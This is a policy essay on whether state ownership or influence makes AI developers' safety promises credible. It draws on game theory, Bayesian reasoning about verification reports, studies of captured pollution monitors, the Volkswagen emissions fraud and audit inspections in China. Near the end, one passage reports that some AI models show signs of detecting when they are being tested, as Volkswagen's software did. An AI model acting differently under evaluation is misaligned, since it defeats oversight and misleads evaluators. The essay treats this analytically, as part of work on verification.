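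Arms-control analysts use similar reasoning in inspection games, which mathematically model an inspector and a party that may be tempted to cheat. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as soon as possible. A state inside the company adds a third player to this two-player game, and it may help either the inspector or the company.

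### Helping the inspector, helping the company or ordering the breach

A state that wants the promise kept can raise both the chance of detection and the penalty. Its director on the company's board may notice that the draft budget has no money for testing, and its officials can withhold a licence or end a manager's career. If the chance of detection rises from 40 to 70 percent, a penalty of about $143 million is enough to deter the developer in the example, and most governments could impose far more.

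A state that wants to protect its investment can lower both the chance that the company is caught breaking a promise and the penalty if it is. It can warn managers that inspectors are coming, delay the inspectors' visas, quietly repay a foreign fine through a subsidy, or waive its own penalties. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The bet would hold him to that limit, but the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to call it off. A fine payable to the company's own government has the same weakness if that government would rather not collect it.

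Fines also deter less as the state's share of the company grows. If the state owns the whole company, a domestic fine moves money from one state account to another. DeepSeek's private owners would bear about 95 percent of a fine, because the state's economic share is only about 4.7 percent. A treaty covering a fully state-owned developer would need penalties that fall on the managers personally or that foreigners impose.

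Finally, the state can order a company to break its promise. Suppose a company would gain nothing from secretly training a forbidden model and expects to lose $400 million abroad if it does. If a ministry threatens to withdraw a licence worth $2 billion unless the company trains the model, the company will probably obey, however sincere its founder was when he signed the promise. A government can give such an order without holding any position in the company, but a state director or party secretary can pass it on privately and check that managers carry it out.

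### Can a government bind itself?

If a state can order or forgive a breach, anyone who relies on the company's promise is also relying on the state. Governments find it hard to make binding promises because they control the means of enforcement. Schelling pointed out that textbooks list being sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because few people would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they could not take it to court. A company loses part of this privilege if its courts will not rule against the state that backs it.

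North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied how the English government won lenders' trust. They argued that a ruler can win trust either by behaving responsibly for a long time or by accepting constraints that make it hard to do otherwise. They thought the first was very rare, because rulers eventually ran short of money and broke their agreements. In 1617, for example, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to repay the loan and demanded that the lenders renew it. The Crown later cut the interest rate to 8 percent and did not repay the principal until 1628.

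The constraints came after the revolution of 1688. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, Parliament could audit the Crown's spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The English had also just removed a king, so the threat to remove another was believable. In 1694 a group of the government's lenders formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans and would have had to stop its own payments if the government stopped paying interest.

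Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. The government wanted the money for a war with France, so the increase does not measure trust alone. But lenders had to be willing to supply the money, and earlier kings had struggled to borrow far less.

North and Weingast accept that reputation can restrain a ruler who expects to need the same lenders again. Reputation is a much weaker restraint when the ruler's survival is at stake, because future loans are worth little to a king who may lose his throne this year. A government that thought it might lose a decisive race in AI could therefore break a safety promise it had kept for years.

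Reputation also failed to restrain rulers when they found other sources of money. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. A Chinese developer that needs foreign chips has a similar reason to stay on good terms with foreigners, but that reason will weaken once Huawei can supply everything it needs. According to Zhang in The Wire China, China's national AI fund aims for self-sufficiency. If the fund succeeds, foreign governments will have less power to punish a broken promise.

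### Signals that cost something

A company or government can make a promise more believable by putting something at risk. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. They describe four kinds and give examples from AI. A state presence can weaken each of them:

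| Kind of signal | Example in AI | How a state can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a public promise that is embarrassing to break | Promising to test models | Keeping the breach out of the domestic press |
| Sunk costs: money spent at the start | Building a test centre | Paying for the centre |
| Instalment costs: a price that continues into the future | Accounting for the chips in a data centre | Stopping the accounting when it becomes inconvenient |
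| Reducible costs: money spent at the start that good behaviour can recover | Investing in models that are easier to interpret | Compensating the company however it behaves |

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) tested all four kinds in experiments. Each could improve credibility when its costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when costs were low. Because credibility depends on these costs, it matters who bears them. If a city government buys a developer a $50 million test centre, the purchase is evidence that the city cares about testing, or about having a famous laboratory, but little evidence of what the developer would give up for safety.

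A state can also strengthen a company's signal by adding its own. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that public and private messages can be powerful when combined. If DeepSeek promised to let foreign experts test its models and the Chinese government promised them visas, a breach would damage both their reputations, and neither could easily blame the other for the lack of access.

All these signals can fail when the stakes are very large. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One problem is power, since the gains from breaking such a promise might dwarf any penalty. Another is changing intentions, since officials leave office or change their minds. Ordinary safety promises have milder versions of both problems. For example, a guaranteed penalty of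 $1 billion deters a breach worth $100 million, but not one worth $10 billion.

Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. They cite research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which found that they saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The Chinese government may therefore discount an American developer's promises even if the US government owns no shares in the company.

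### What a clean report is worth

Verification can make up for weak promises, but only if a violator is less likely than a compliant company to get a clean report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from evidence, shows how much a report should count. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Imagine 1,000 developers, of which 800 keep their promise. Before seeing any report, an outsider should therefore be 80 percent confident in any one of them. A compliant company gets a clean report 95 percent of the time, so 760 of the 800 get one. An independent reporter also clears 40 percent of violators, because they hide the evidence well, which adds another 80 clean reports. Of the 840 companies with clean reports, 760 deserve them:

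(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.905

Now suppose the reporter answers to the same political authority as the company and clears 85 percent of violators. Violators now receive 170 clean reports instead of 80, and the outsider's confidence after a clean report is 760/930, or 0.817, less than two percentage points higher than before reading it.

The state's presence could make up for this by getting more companies to comply. To bring confidence after a clean report back to 0.905, the share of companies that comply would have to rise from 0.80 to about 0.895, which means the state would have to prevent nearly half of all violations. In general, the odds of compliance must rise by the same factor as a violator's chance of getting a clean report. Here that chance rises from 0.40 to 0.85, a factor of 2.125, so the odds of compliance must rise from 4:1 to 8.5:1.

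Criticism from such a reporter can be very informative, because officials have little reason to embarrass a company that their superiors want to protect. Suppose they fault a compliant company 1 percent of the time and a violator 15 percent of the time. One critical report would then cut confidence that the company is complying from 80 to 21 percent.

### Second reports

A second report helps if its author could have caught what the first one missed. Continuing the example:

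| Evidence | Confidence that the company complies |
|---|---|
| No report | 0.800 |
| One clean report from a reporter under the company's political authority | 0.817 |
| One clean report from an independent reporter | 0.905 |
| A second clean report that repeats the first | 0.905 |
| A second clean report whose author copies the first half the time and investigates the other half | 0.930 |
| A second clean report from a separate, equally good investigation | 0.958 |

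It would take eight clean reports from reporters under the same political authority as the company to match one from an independent reporter, even if the eight reporters' errors were unrelated. Their errors probably would be related, because an instruction from above that leads one official to overlook a failed test is likely to reach the other seven.

Reports can overlap even when nobody gives their authors instructions. A developer might publish its test results, a state institute might review them, and a regulator might rely on that review when it registers the model. All three favourable documents would then depend on the developer's original tests. Reports from two foreign laboratories can also overlap if both laboratories use the same list of questions. Before counting a second report as new evidence, a reader should check whether its author had separate access to the model, used different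 tests and could have published a different result without the first author's permission.

A government with authority over several companies can also link their behaviour. If five private developers each had a 20 percent chance of breaking a promise, and each decided independently, the chance that all five would break it would be 1 in 3,125. If one government decided for all of them and had a 20 percent chance of ordering a breach, that chance would be 1 in 5. A foreign government that had spread its trust over the five developers would then be relying on a single decision.

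### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to be lenient with it. Zhang warned of this conflict of interest in the proposed American stakes, and critics in Washington share the concern. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that the government might become less willing to impose or enforce safety rules because they could reduce the value of its investment (*Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*). According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren is similarly concerned that a government with a stake would have reason to go easy on a developer and then to rescue it if it began to fail.

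A government stake could be worth a lot. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. But the American government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. A 5 percent stake would add a claim to about 4 cents of each dollar of profit to the 21 cents in tax. If a six-month delay cut OpenAI's $852 billion value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on that stake, which is very little for a government that spends roughly $7 trillion a year.

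The political interest may matter more than the money. Tax revenue from one company attracts little attention, but anyone can look up a share price, and officials like to take credit for a good investment. Axios reported that Trump, discussing the Intel stake, said he "should be a stockbroker." One person familiar with the talks told NOTUS that the government might pay the returns to households as a dividend. If it did, a safety rule that reduced the payments would also be unpopular with voters.

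Such pressure would be hardest to detect where officials have a lot of discretion. In June 2026, while the talks about stakes were under way, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review, according to Fortune (2026). An official who wanted to protect the government's investment could ask fewer questions during the review without breaking any rule.

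China's leaders have a similar conflict between growth and control. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping warned party leaders not to let AI "spiral out of control" while the government was pushing companies to outpace their foreign rivals. State shareholdings add to this conflict, which already existed because the same leadership is responsible for both.

Supporters of public ownership reply that a government has more to lose from a disaster than a private investor does, and would use its position to prevent one. Sanders argues that board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens" (quoted in *AI* by the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank). Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for full public ownership, partly because Congress could oversee the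 developers more rigorously than venture capitalists have.

A government would suffer from an AI disaster whether or not it owned shares in the company responsible. If an accident with a model cost the United States $500 billion and made OpenAI worthless, a 5 percent government stake would add $42.6 billion to that loss, an increase of less than a tenth. Shares therefore add little to a government's reasons for caution, but they may give it information and votes, which would let it act on the reasons it already has.

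A small stake without a board seat or special rights is therefore the least attractive arrangement for safety, because it gives the government some interest in a high share price and almost no new power to stop a dangerous release. Sanders's bill would give the government a much larger financial interest, but also enough votes to block decisions. Governments can get some of the same control without owning shares, as the Trump administration did when it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

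The American Action Forum warns that government directors at competing companies would have reason to manage the whole industry and suppress competition. That could help safety, because a state with shares in every leading developer would gain little if one of them cut its testing to overtake another. But competition also gives companies a reason to expose one another's failures. The warning that led to the June restrictions on Anthropic's models came from another American company. If one owner had held shares in both companies, it might have preferred to handle the matter quietly.

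### What to find out about a particular state

How a state presence affects a promise's credibility depends mostly on what the state would gain if the company broke that promise. A government would bear much of the damage if one of its own companies released a model that helped someone make a pathogen, so its presence may well make a promise to test for that danger more credible. But the government might be the main beneficiary if the company secretly trained a model for cyberattacks, so its presence could make a promise not to do so less credible.

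The state's position in the company also has to be strong enough to affect whether the company keeps its promise. The investors who brought most of the state's money into DeepSeek have no votes and reportedly receive little information, so they can do little to detect or stop a breach. The national AI fund might be able to do more, depending on the terms of its unpublished agreement.

The value of a promise also depends on whether anyone at home can punish the state for protecting the company. American courts and legislators can act against the administration, and a new president can publish what the last one hid, whereas no Chinese institution can overrule the party leadership. This makes an American promise worth more, though the advantage is smaller if Patell and Guest are right that voters would forgive a breach at a rival's expense. Foreign punishment can partly make up for a lack of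 domestic punishment as long as the state needs foreign chips, customers or capital.

The value of a report that finds no violations depends on who employs the evaluators and who can block publication. A state-funded institute may still be fairly independent if it has a record of criticising state-backed companies. If it has never published a critical finding, a reader should assume that it usually passes companies that break their commitments.

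A government's record of keeping promises is useful evidence if it had a strong reason to break them. A government that let inspectors publish an embarrassing finding, or delayed a profitable launch by a company it partly owned, has given evidence about what it will do next time. Years of keeping promises it had little reason to break are much weaker evidence. James I, for example, paid the first year's interest on a loan and then stopped paying.

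## Do companies with a state presence behave more safely?

AI developers have not existed long enough to show whether those with a state presence keep their safety promises better than the rest. In older industries, researchers have studied companies with party committees, public owners or former officials as managers. Some studies found better conduct where the party was present, while others found many more deaths where managers had ties to the state.

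### Party committees, workers' benefits and pollution

The party requires any workplace with three full members to have a party organisation, which creates a natural experiment. A company with three members is probably much like a company with two, apart from the rule, so if conditions for workers jump at three members, the party organisation is the likely cause. Long and Yang (2022), in *CCP committees, worker benefits and firm performance*, applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to a 2006 nationwide survey of private companies. They found that party committees improved conditions for workers, including pensions, unemployment insurance and workplace safety.

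The result applies most directly to companies near the threshold, which had only a handful of party members, while a leading AI developer may have hundreds. Some companies may also have chosen whether to reach the threshold. An owner who wanted a committee could have hired a third member, and might have treated the staff well even without one.

Guo (2024), in *Do private firms invest more in environmental protection under political control?*, used a 2013 survey of 4,667 private companies, about 45 percent of which had party committees. Companies with committees reported spending more on reducing pollution, even when Guo matched them with similar companies that had none. The link was stronger where the owner was also the party secretary, and weaker where a family held most of the shares. But owners or their main investors filled in the questionnaires, and one of the survey's organisers was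 the party's United Front Work Department, which handles relations with private business. Owners may have given the answers they thought the party wanted. Higher spending also doesn't show that a company polluted less, since it can buy equipment and not use it.

A third study, Huang and Yang's *The role of political party in firm environmental governance* (2025), examined environmental penalties before and after the 2018 governance code required listed companies to set up party organisations. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period when a rule affects one more than the other. Huang and Yang found that the requirement made penalties significantly less likely, especially in heavily polluting industries and in regions with dirty air. Companies with party branches also cut their air and water emissions and received less in environmental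 subsidies.

The code covered every listed company, so the comparison has no exempt group and depends on how companies differed beforehand. China also introduced an environmental protection tax in 2018, which gave heavy polluters another reason to change.

Researchers who studied the same rule change found that opportunistic share sales by company insiders became about 17 percent less common. This fits how the party works, since it disciplines individuals, and an executive who abuses inside information risks their party career. The finding is some evidence that a party branch can restrain managers, though opportunistic share sales have little in common with skipping a safety test.

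### Fewer penalties or fewer violations

Huang and Yang's result on penalties has two possible explanations, because the number of penalties depends on officials as well as companies:

penalties = violations × share of violations that officials punish

Suppose a group of companies commits 200 violations a year and officials punish half of them, for 100 penalties. The next year there are 70 penalties. The public record would be the same whether the companies cut their violations to 140 and officials still punished half, or the companies committed 200 again and officials punished only 35 percent.

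A party branch could plausibly reduce either emissions or penalties. Its official duties include overseeing the company's compliance with the law, so it might press managers to repair a treatment plant. Its secretary also knows people in the local party, and one of them might ask the environmental bureau to hold off on a penalty. Huang and Yang's finding on emissions is therefore better evidence of safer behavior than their finding on penalties, as long as the emissions figures did not come from the companies.

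The same problem affects research on honesty. More than 98 percent of listed Chinese companies report every year that their internal controls work, according to *Non-State Shareholder Governance and the Authenticity of Internal Control Information Disclosure* (Bao, Abdullah and Shah, 2025). The study covered 1,238 state-owned companies from 2012 to 2023 and found that those with more directors appointed by private shareholders reported less truthfully. This could mean that state directors make a company more candid, or that regulators and auditors are more lenient with companies that have state-dominated boards. Bao and colleagues could count a report as false only if something else had exposed a problem, such as a penalty from the securities regulator, corrected accounts or a critical audit opinion, so lenient treatment would make those companies look more honest than they are.

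Some outcomes are much harder for a friendly official to change:

| Outcome | Who records it | How protection could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Regulators | Officials ignore violations |
| Survey answers | Owners and managers | They say what the authorities like to hear |
| Deaths at work | Companies and safety authorities | They hide deaths, though families and colleagues know of them |
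| Instrument readings | Whoever runs the instrument | The operator tampers with it, though a second instrument may expose this |

### Deaths at politically connected companies

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) covers 1,332 worker deaths between 2008 and 2013 at listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals, metals and construction. It classes a company as connected if a top executive had once been mayor or vice-mayor of the company's home city, or had held a post of at least that rank in provincial or central government.

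Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at the others. The rate was still two to three times as high after Fisman and Wang allowed for differences in size, industry, province and state ownership. The same companies also had higher death rates when they employed a former official than when they did not.

Fisman and Wang also looked at enforcement, using companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period:

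| Share of company-years with: | Connected | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| A reported major safety violation, in years without a death | 0% | 4.6% |
| A reported major safety violation, in years with a death | About 16% | About 16% |
| A fine for pollution | 7.1% | 17.0% |

On their own, the first and last rows suggest that former officials made companies safer and cleaner. The difference in the first row could be due to chance, because such reports were rare, but it also fits the paper's explanation that connections kept inspectors away until somebody died. After a fatal accident, the protection seems to have ended. Over the next 30 trading days, the shares of connected companies fell by about 8 percent relative to those of other companies, and connected executives often left.

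The study has two main weaknesses. First, companies do not hire former officials at random, and one that is about to start more dangerous work might hire a former vice-mayor to help it get permits. Second, deaths can go unreported. Yang and Krul (2022) warn that official figures on Chinese mining safety may be unreliable because companies have concealed many accidents. If connected companies are better at hiding deaths, the true gap is wider than the one Fisman and Wang found.

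A former official in management is not a state presence either, since he no longer holds a post on the state's behalf. Fisman and Wang's results did not change when they controlled for the state's shareholding, which suggests that personal ties have a separate effect. Someone assessing an AI developer should therefore read its executives' biographies as well as its share register.

Regulators' incentives had a large effect on workplace deaths. In 2005, Chinese provinces began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred safety regulators and other local officials from promotion if workplace deaths in their area exceeded a target. Provinces adopted these rules at different times, so Fisman and Wang could compare them. Death rates fell after the rules came in, mostly at connected companies. Pollution fines at connected companies also fell. Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies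 had begun using their connections to avoid pollution controls instead of safety rules.

### Local officials and distant ones

More than 90 percent of the connected executives in Fisman and Wang's study came from city governments, so their results mostly concern local ties. Research on coal mines also points to local officials. In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2017) studied what happened when the central government handed control of the industry to the provinces and later took it back. They argue that local governments that collude with mines let them use dangerous methods which produce more coal. An earlier version, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011), compared the years of local control, 1998 to 2000, with the years before and after, using provincial data from 1995 to 2005.

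Death rates were higher under local control. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from a single three-year episode, when the coal industry was also changing in other ways. Jia and Nie's model also predicts fewer deaths where the press reports more on mines, because exposure makes collusion riskier.

A later reform moved control in the other direction, taking environmental enforcement away from China's county governments from 2016 and giving it to the cities above them. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources*, which combines national data with fieldwork in five provinces, concludes that this can reduce air pollution. The reform gave inspectors few additional resources, so the more likely reason is that local elites lost influence over the inspectors. Ties to the central government may have different effects from local ones. *Not all political ties are the same* hypothesizes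 that companies with high-level ties pollute less than companies with none, while those with low-level ties pollute more, because the two levels of government put different pressures on them.

The location of an AI developer's state shareholder therefore matters. Yangzhou's 1 percent stake in Moonshot AI gives the city's officials a reason to want the company to prosper, but they do not regulate companies in Beijing. A Beijing city fund has also reportedly invested in Moonshot. That stake deserves much more attention than Yangzhou's, whatever its size, because Beijing's internet authority helps decide whether the company may offer a chatbot to the public.

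### When the government runs the instruments

Governments also misreport to their superiors. Chinese city leaders' careers depend partly on air quality, and for years their own staff ran the air monitors. The central government then introduced automatic monitoring, city by city. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) makes 654 separate comparisons of official readings from just before and just after the switches.

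Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed up. The air is very unlikely to have become that much dirtier on the day each city changed its equipment, so the old figures had shown only about 74 percent of the pollution that the new monitors recorded (1 ÷ 1.35). Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and those with worse actual pollution. People also began searching online for face masks and air filters much more often, which suggests that the old figures had misled them.

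Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result and found that it held with different weather data and statistical choices. In one subsample, satellite data also showed a change at the time of the switch, but it was far too small to explain the jump.

Manipulation continued after automation, because city staff could still spray water near a sensor. In 2016 the central government hired six private companies to run the stations. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities responded by giving these companies other work. A city's chance of signing a contract in a given quarter with the company running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five companies, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

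After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings did not change. Local officials also punished fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the arrangement cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of the improvement the reform had brought in these cities.

Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, questions whether the satellite data can prove this. The data average pollution over a wide area, so they could miss a real improvement close to a station, for example if a city had moved its dirtiest workshops a few kilometres away. A city might also hire the company that runs its stations simply for convenience. But Yang describes a proven case in the city of Linfen, where people blocked the monitors' air inlets and sprayed water on the sensors, which cut readings by 30 to 50 percent.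 The authorities detained sixteen people, including environmental officials and staff of the private operator.

American local governments may have manipulated pollution monitoring in similar ways. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether pollution monitors stopped sampling when the air was likely to be bad. A monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, the study found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

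China's central government chose and paid the air-monitoring companies to keep them independent of the cities, but the cities found another way to pay them. Anyone who relies on an outside evaluator of AI models should therefore find out who else pays it.

### American public utilities

State ownership can weaken enforcement in a democracy too. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares public and private facilities that do the same job under the same American laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

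Public power plants and hospitals were 20 percent more likely than private ones to commit high-priority violations, the more serious kind, according to a summary published by LSE. When they broke the law, they were 20 percent less likely to be fined. Public water utilities committed 14 percent more health violations, such as exceeding the limit for a contaminant. They were also 29 percent more likely to commit monitoring violations, such as failing to test the water on time or to tell customers the results. Monitoring violations are the closest parallel to an AI developer failing to test its models after promising to do so.

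The figures for power plants and hospitals show how badly a count of fines can mislead. If violations are 20 percent more common at public facilities than at private ones, but each is 20 percent less likely to lead to a fine, the public facilities will receive 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times as many fines and look slightly better on that measure alone.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the difference to politics and money. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while the head of a public utility has to persuade elected officials to raise prices. When a regulator fines a public body, the people it is supposed to protect end up paying, and it can rarely threaten to close the body. Public bodies may also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that violated the Endangered Species Act, then won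 an exemption from Congress.

The study's main weakness is that public and private facilities may differ in ways the data do not capture. Konisky and Teodoro controlled for local income, poverty and unemployment, but old buildings or polluted rivers could still explain part of the gap. States also fail to report some violations of the water law, and if they are more lenient with public utilities, the real gap is larger. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation and suggested better incentives and more help for public bodies as alternatives.

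Most of these bodies are wholly state-owned and have no competitors, so their experience is a better guide to a fully nationalised AI developer than to one that is 5 percent state-owned.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen more closely resembles a partly state-owned AI developer, since it competes with private rivals around the world. The German state of Lower Saxony, where the company has its headquarters, held 20 percent of the votes and two of the twenty seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Some major decisions needed more than 80 percent of the votes, so Lower Saxony could block them alone. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund held another 17 percent.

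Between about 2008 and 2015 Volkswagen sold some 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The cars kept their pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some American models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from several diesel cars on ordinary roads. They published their readings in 2014, which led American regulators to investigate. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models.

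There is no public evidence that Lower Saxony's directors knew about the software. A supervisory board discusses investments, factories and senior appointments, and would not normally review engine software. Lower Saxony's board seats and fifth of the votes were evidently not enough for it to detect a fraud that engineers and managers wanted to hide. German regulators also failed to uncover it before the Americans did.

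Lower Saxony also had strong reasons to protect the company, which employed more than 100,000 people there. In October 2015 the state's premier, Stephan Weil, who sat on the supervisory board, showed Volkswagen a draft of his speech about the scandal to the state parliament. When the press reported this in 2017, he said he had done so to check the facts.

State ownership did not prevent punishment once Volkswagen's emissions fraud was public. In 2018 prosecutors in Lower Saxony fined the company €1 billion, all of which went to the state's treasury. Lower Saxony owned about 12 percent of Volkswagen's capital, so its share of the loss was roughly €120 million. A state with a small stake can therefore profit from fining a company it partly owns, at least when foreigners have already exposed the offence.

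One company is not enough evidence to tell whether state ownership makes fraud more likely. Fiat Chrysler, which had no comparable government shareholder, paid about $800 million in 2019 to settle American claims that it had also used software to cheat on diesel emissions tests.

### How far this carries to AI safety

These studies justify only a weak expectation about any particular AI developer. None of them examines golden shares or small stakes held through investment funds, which are the most common known state holdings in Chinese AI companies. The research on party committees covers ordinary private and listed companies, few of which were much like DeepSeek.

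The results are fairly consistent with the idea that a state presence mainly helps with things that senior leaders want and can measure. Pensions and pollution control were official goals when party committees seemed to improve them, and workplace deaths fell once promotions depended on them. If so, a state presence in a Chinese AI developer should help most with the political content tests that the law already requires, and much less with testing whether an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen, unless senior leaders start asking for the results.

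Pressure to move quickly makes the comparison with pollution less encouraging. Even after Chinese leaders declared a "war on pollution" in 2013, city officials falsified readings because growth also mattered to their careers. In AI, both Beijing and Washington want their companies to stay ahead, and officials in a city with a famous developer want it to list on the stock exchange soon. A state director who delayed a model for two months might be going against what his own ministry wants.

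AI also has no accident data comparable to Fisman and Wang's death counts. Suppose developers with a state presence had a 6 percent chance of a serious accident each year and the others had a 2 percent chance. If researchers followed five of each for five years, the more dangerous group would still have a 21 percent chance of no accidents (0.94²⁵), and the safer group a 60 percent chance (0.98²⁵). Researchers could therefore easily miss a threefold difference in risk until after a serious accident.

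Independent tests of released models are the closest thing to a direct measurement. A foreign laboratory can download many Chinese models and test them without permission from the company or its government, much as the West Virginia researchers could test Volkswagen's cars by driving them. But some AI models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's engine software did, and outsiders cannot download models that a company keeps private.

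If China made officials' promotions depend on AI safety, the record of workplace deaths suggests that companies with close ties to those officials would improve the most. The record of air monitoring suggests that the results would depend heavily on the target chosen. Officials who had to keep down the number of reported AI accidents could do so most easily by discouraging reports.

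## What happened when foreigners inspected state-influenced companies

A foreign laboratory can test a model it has downloaded, but inspectors have to go inside the company to find out which tests it ran before release or what it has trained in secret. American audit inspectors have had that kind of access to accounting firms in China since 2022, after more than a decade of refusals. They check accounts rather than AI models, but an AI inspector would face the same government and many of the same secrecy laws. In Britain, a government-supervised laboratory spent years examining source code from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker.

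### How American inspectors reached Chinese audit files

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, supervises it. PCAOB inspectors read the auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and found, and judge whether that evidence supports the auditor's opinion of the accounts, without repeating the audit themselves.

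The PCAOB had sought inspections in mainland China since 2007. It inspected a few small firms in Hong Kong, but after 2010 the Chinese authorities blocked its inspections there too. Their objections included state-secrets laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it could not properly inspect firms in either place. The finding covered 35 audit firms on the mainland and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Conventus Law (2022). The PCAOB reported that Chinese officials had said access required a cooperative agreement, but kept taking positions that prevented any agreement from being completed or carried out.

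The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government blocked inspection of the company's auditor for three years in a row. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on its agreement with China explains that the count began with 2021, so the first bans could have come in 2024.

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. It tested that access in the autumn, and in December it withdrew its 2021 finding that it could not fully inspect those firms. Later that month Congress reduced the number of consecutive years without full inspection that would trigger a US trading ban on a company's shares from three to two.

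Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB (2022)). Congress decides the PCAOB's powers, so she had an obvious reason to credit it, but the timing supports her claim. China signed within 20 months of the law, after thirteen years of requests had achieved almost nothing. In April 2022 its regulator had already proposed dropping the requirement that Chinese officials lead on-site inspections. Fortune (2022) called this a rare admission that secrecy threatened the country's financial system.

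### How strong the threat is

The threat of delisting worked partly because it applied to Chinese companies as a group. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *The Appropriate Legal Process for the Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* (2025) notes that the PCAOB could, in principle, declare all of China closed because of a general policy that blocked a single audit. Every Chinese company could therefore have lost its American listing to protect one state-owned company's papers, so private companies such as Alibaba had a reason to want the files opened.

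China could also avoid the penalty by refusing access one year and restoring it the next, because the law's ban requires two consecutive blocked years. Audit papers are still useful after a year's delay, but the same delay would matter more in AI because the technology changes so quickly.

Carrying out the threat would hurt Americans too. The committee put American investors' holdings of US-listed Chinese shares at about $620 billion, and warned that Chinese investors might retaliate by selling some of their $370 billion in American shares and $1.3 trillion in bonds. The threat has also weakened as companies have become less dependent on American investors. Chinese companies raised $14 billion in American share offerings in 2021 but only $2 billion in 2024. Still, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2025) lists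 286 of them, worth $1.1 trillion, on the main American exchanges in March 2025.

Two weeks before the protocol, five of the most sensitive companies announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. All five were large and state-owned, and they included PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but leaving also meant that the PCAOB could not inspect their future audits. An AI developer could similarly keep its most sensitive work from being inspected by moving it to a company that an agreement does not cover.

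The law gives the United States no comparable leverage over most specialised Chinese AI developers. Alibaba and Baidu are listed in the United States, but Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not. Even for Alibaba, PCAOB inspectors can review only how an accounting firm audited the company's finances.

Visitors without such leverage have had less success. Members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, toured Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in July 2026. *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (Li, 2026) reported that it was their first such trip since 2019. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, reported that they could not get meetings with some of China's leading technology companies. The commission had recently called for tighter export controls on China, so the companies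 had little to gain from seeing it.

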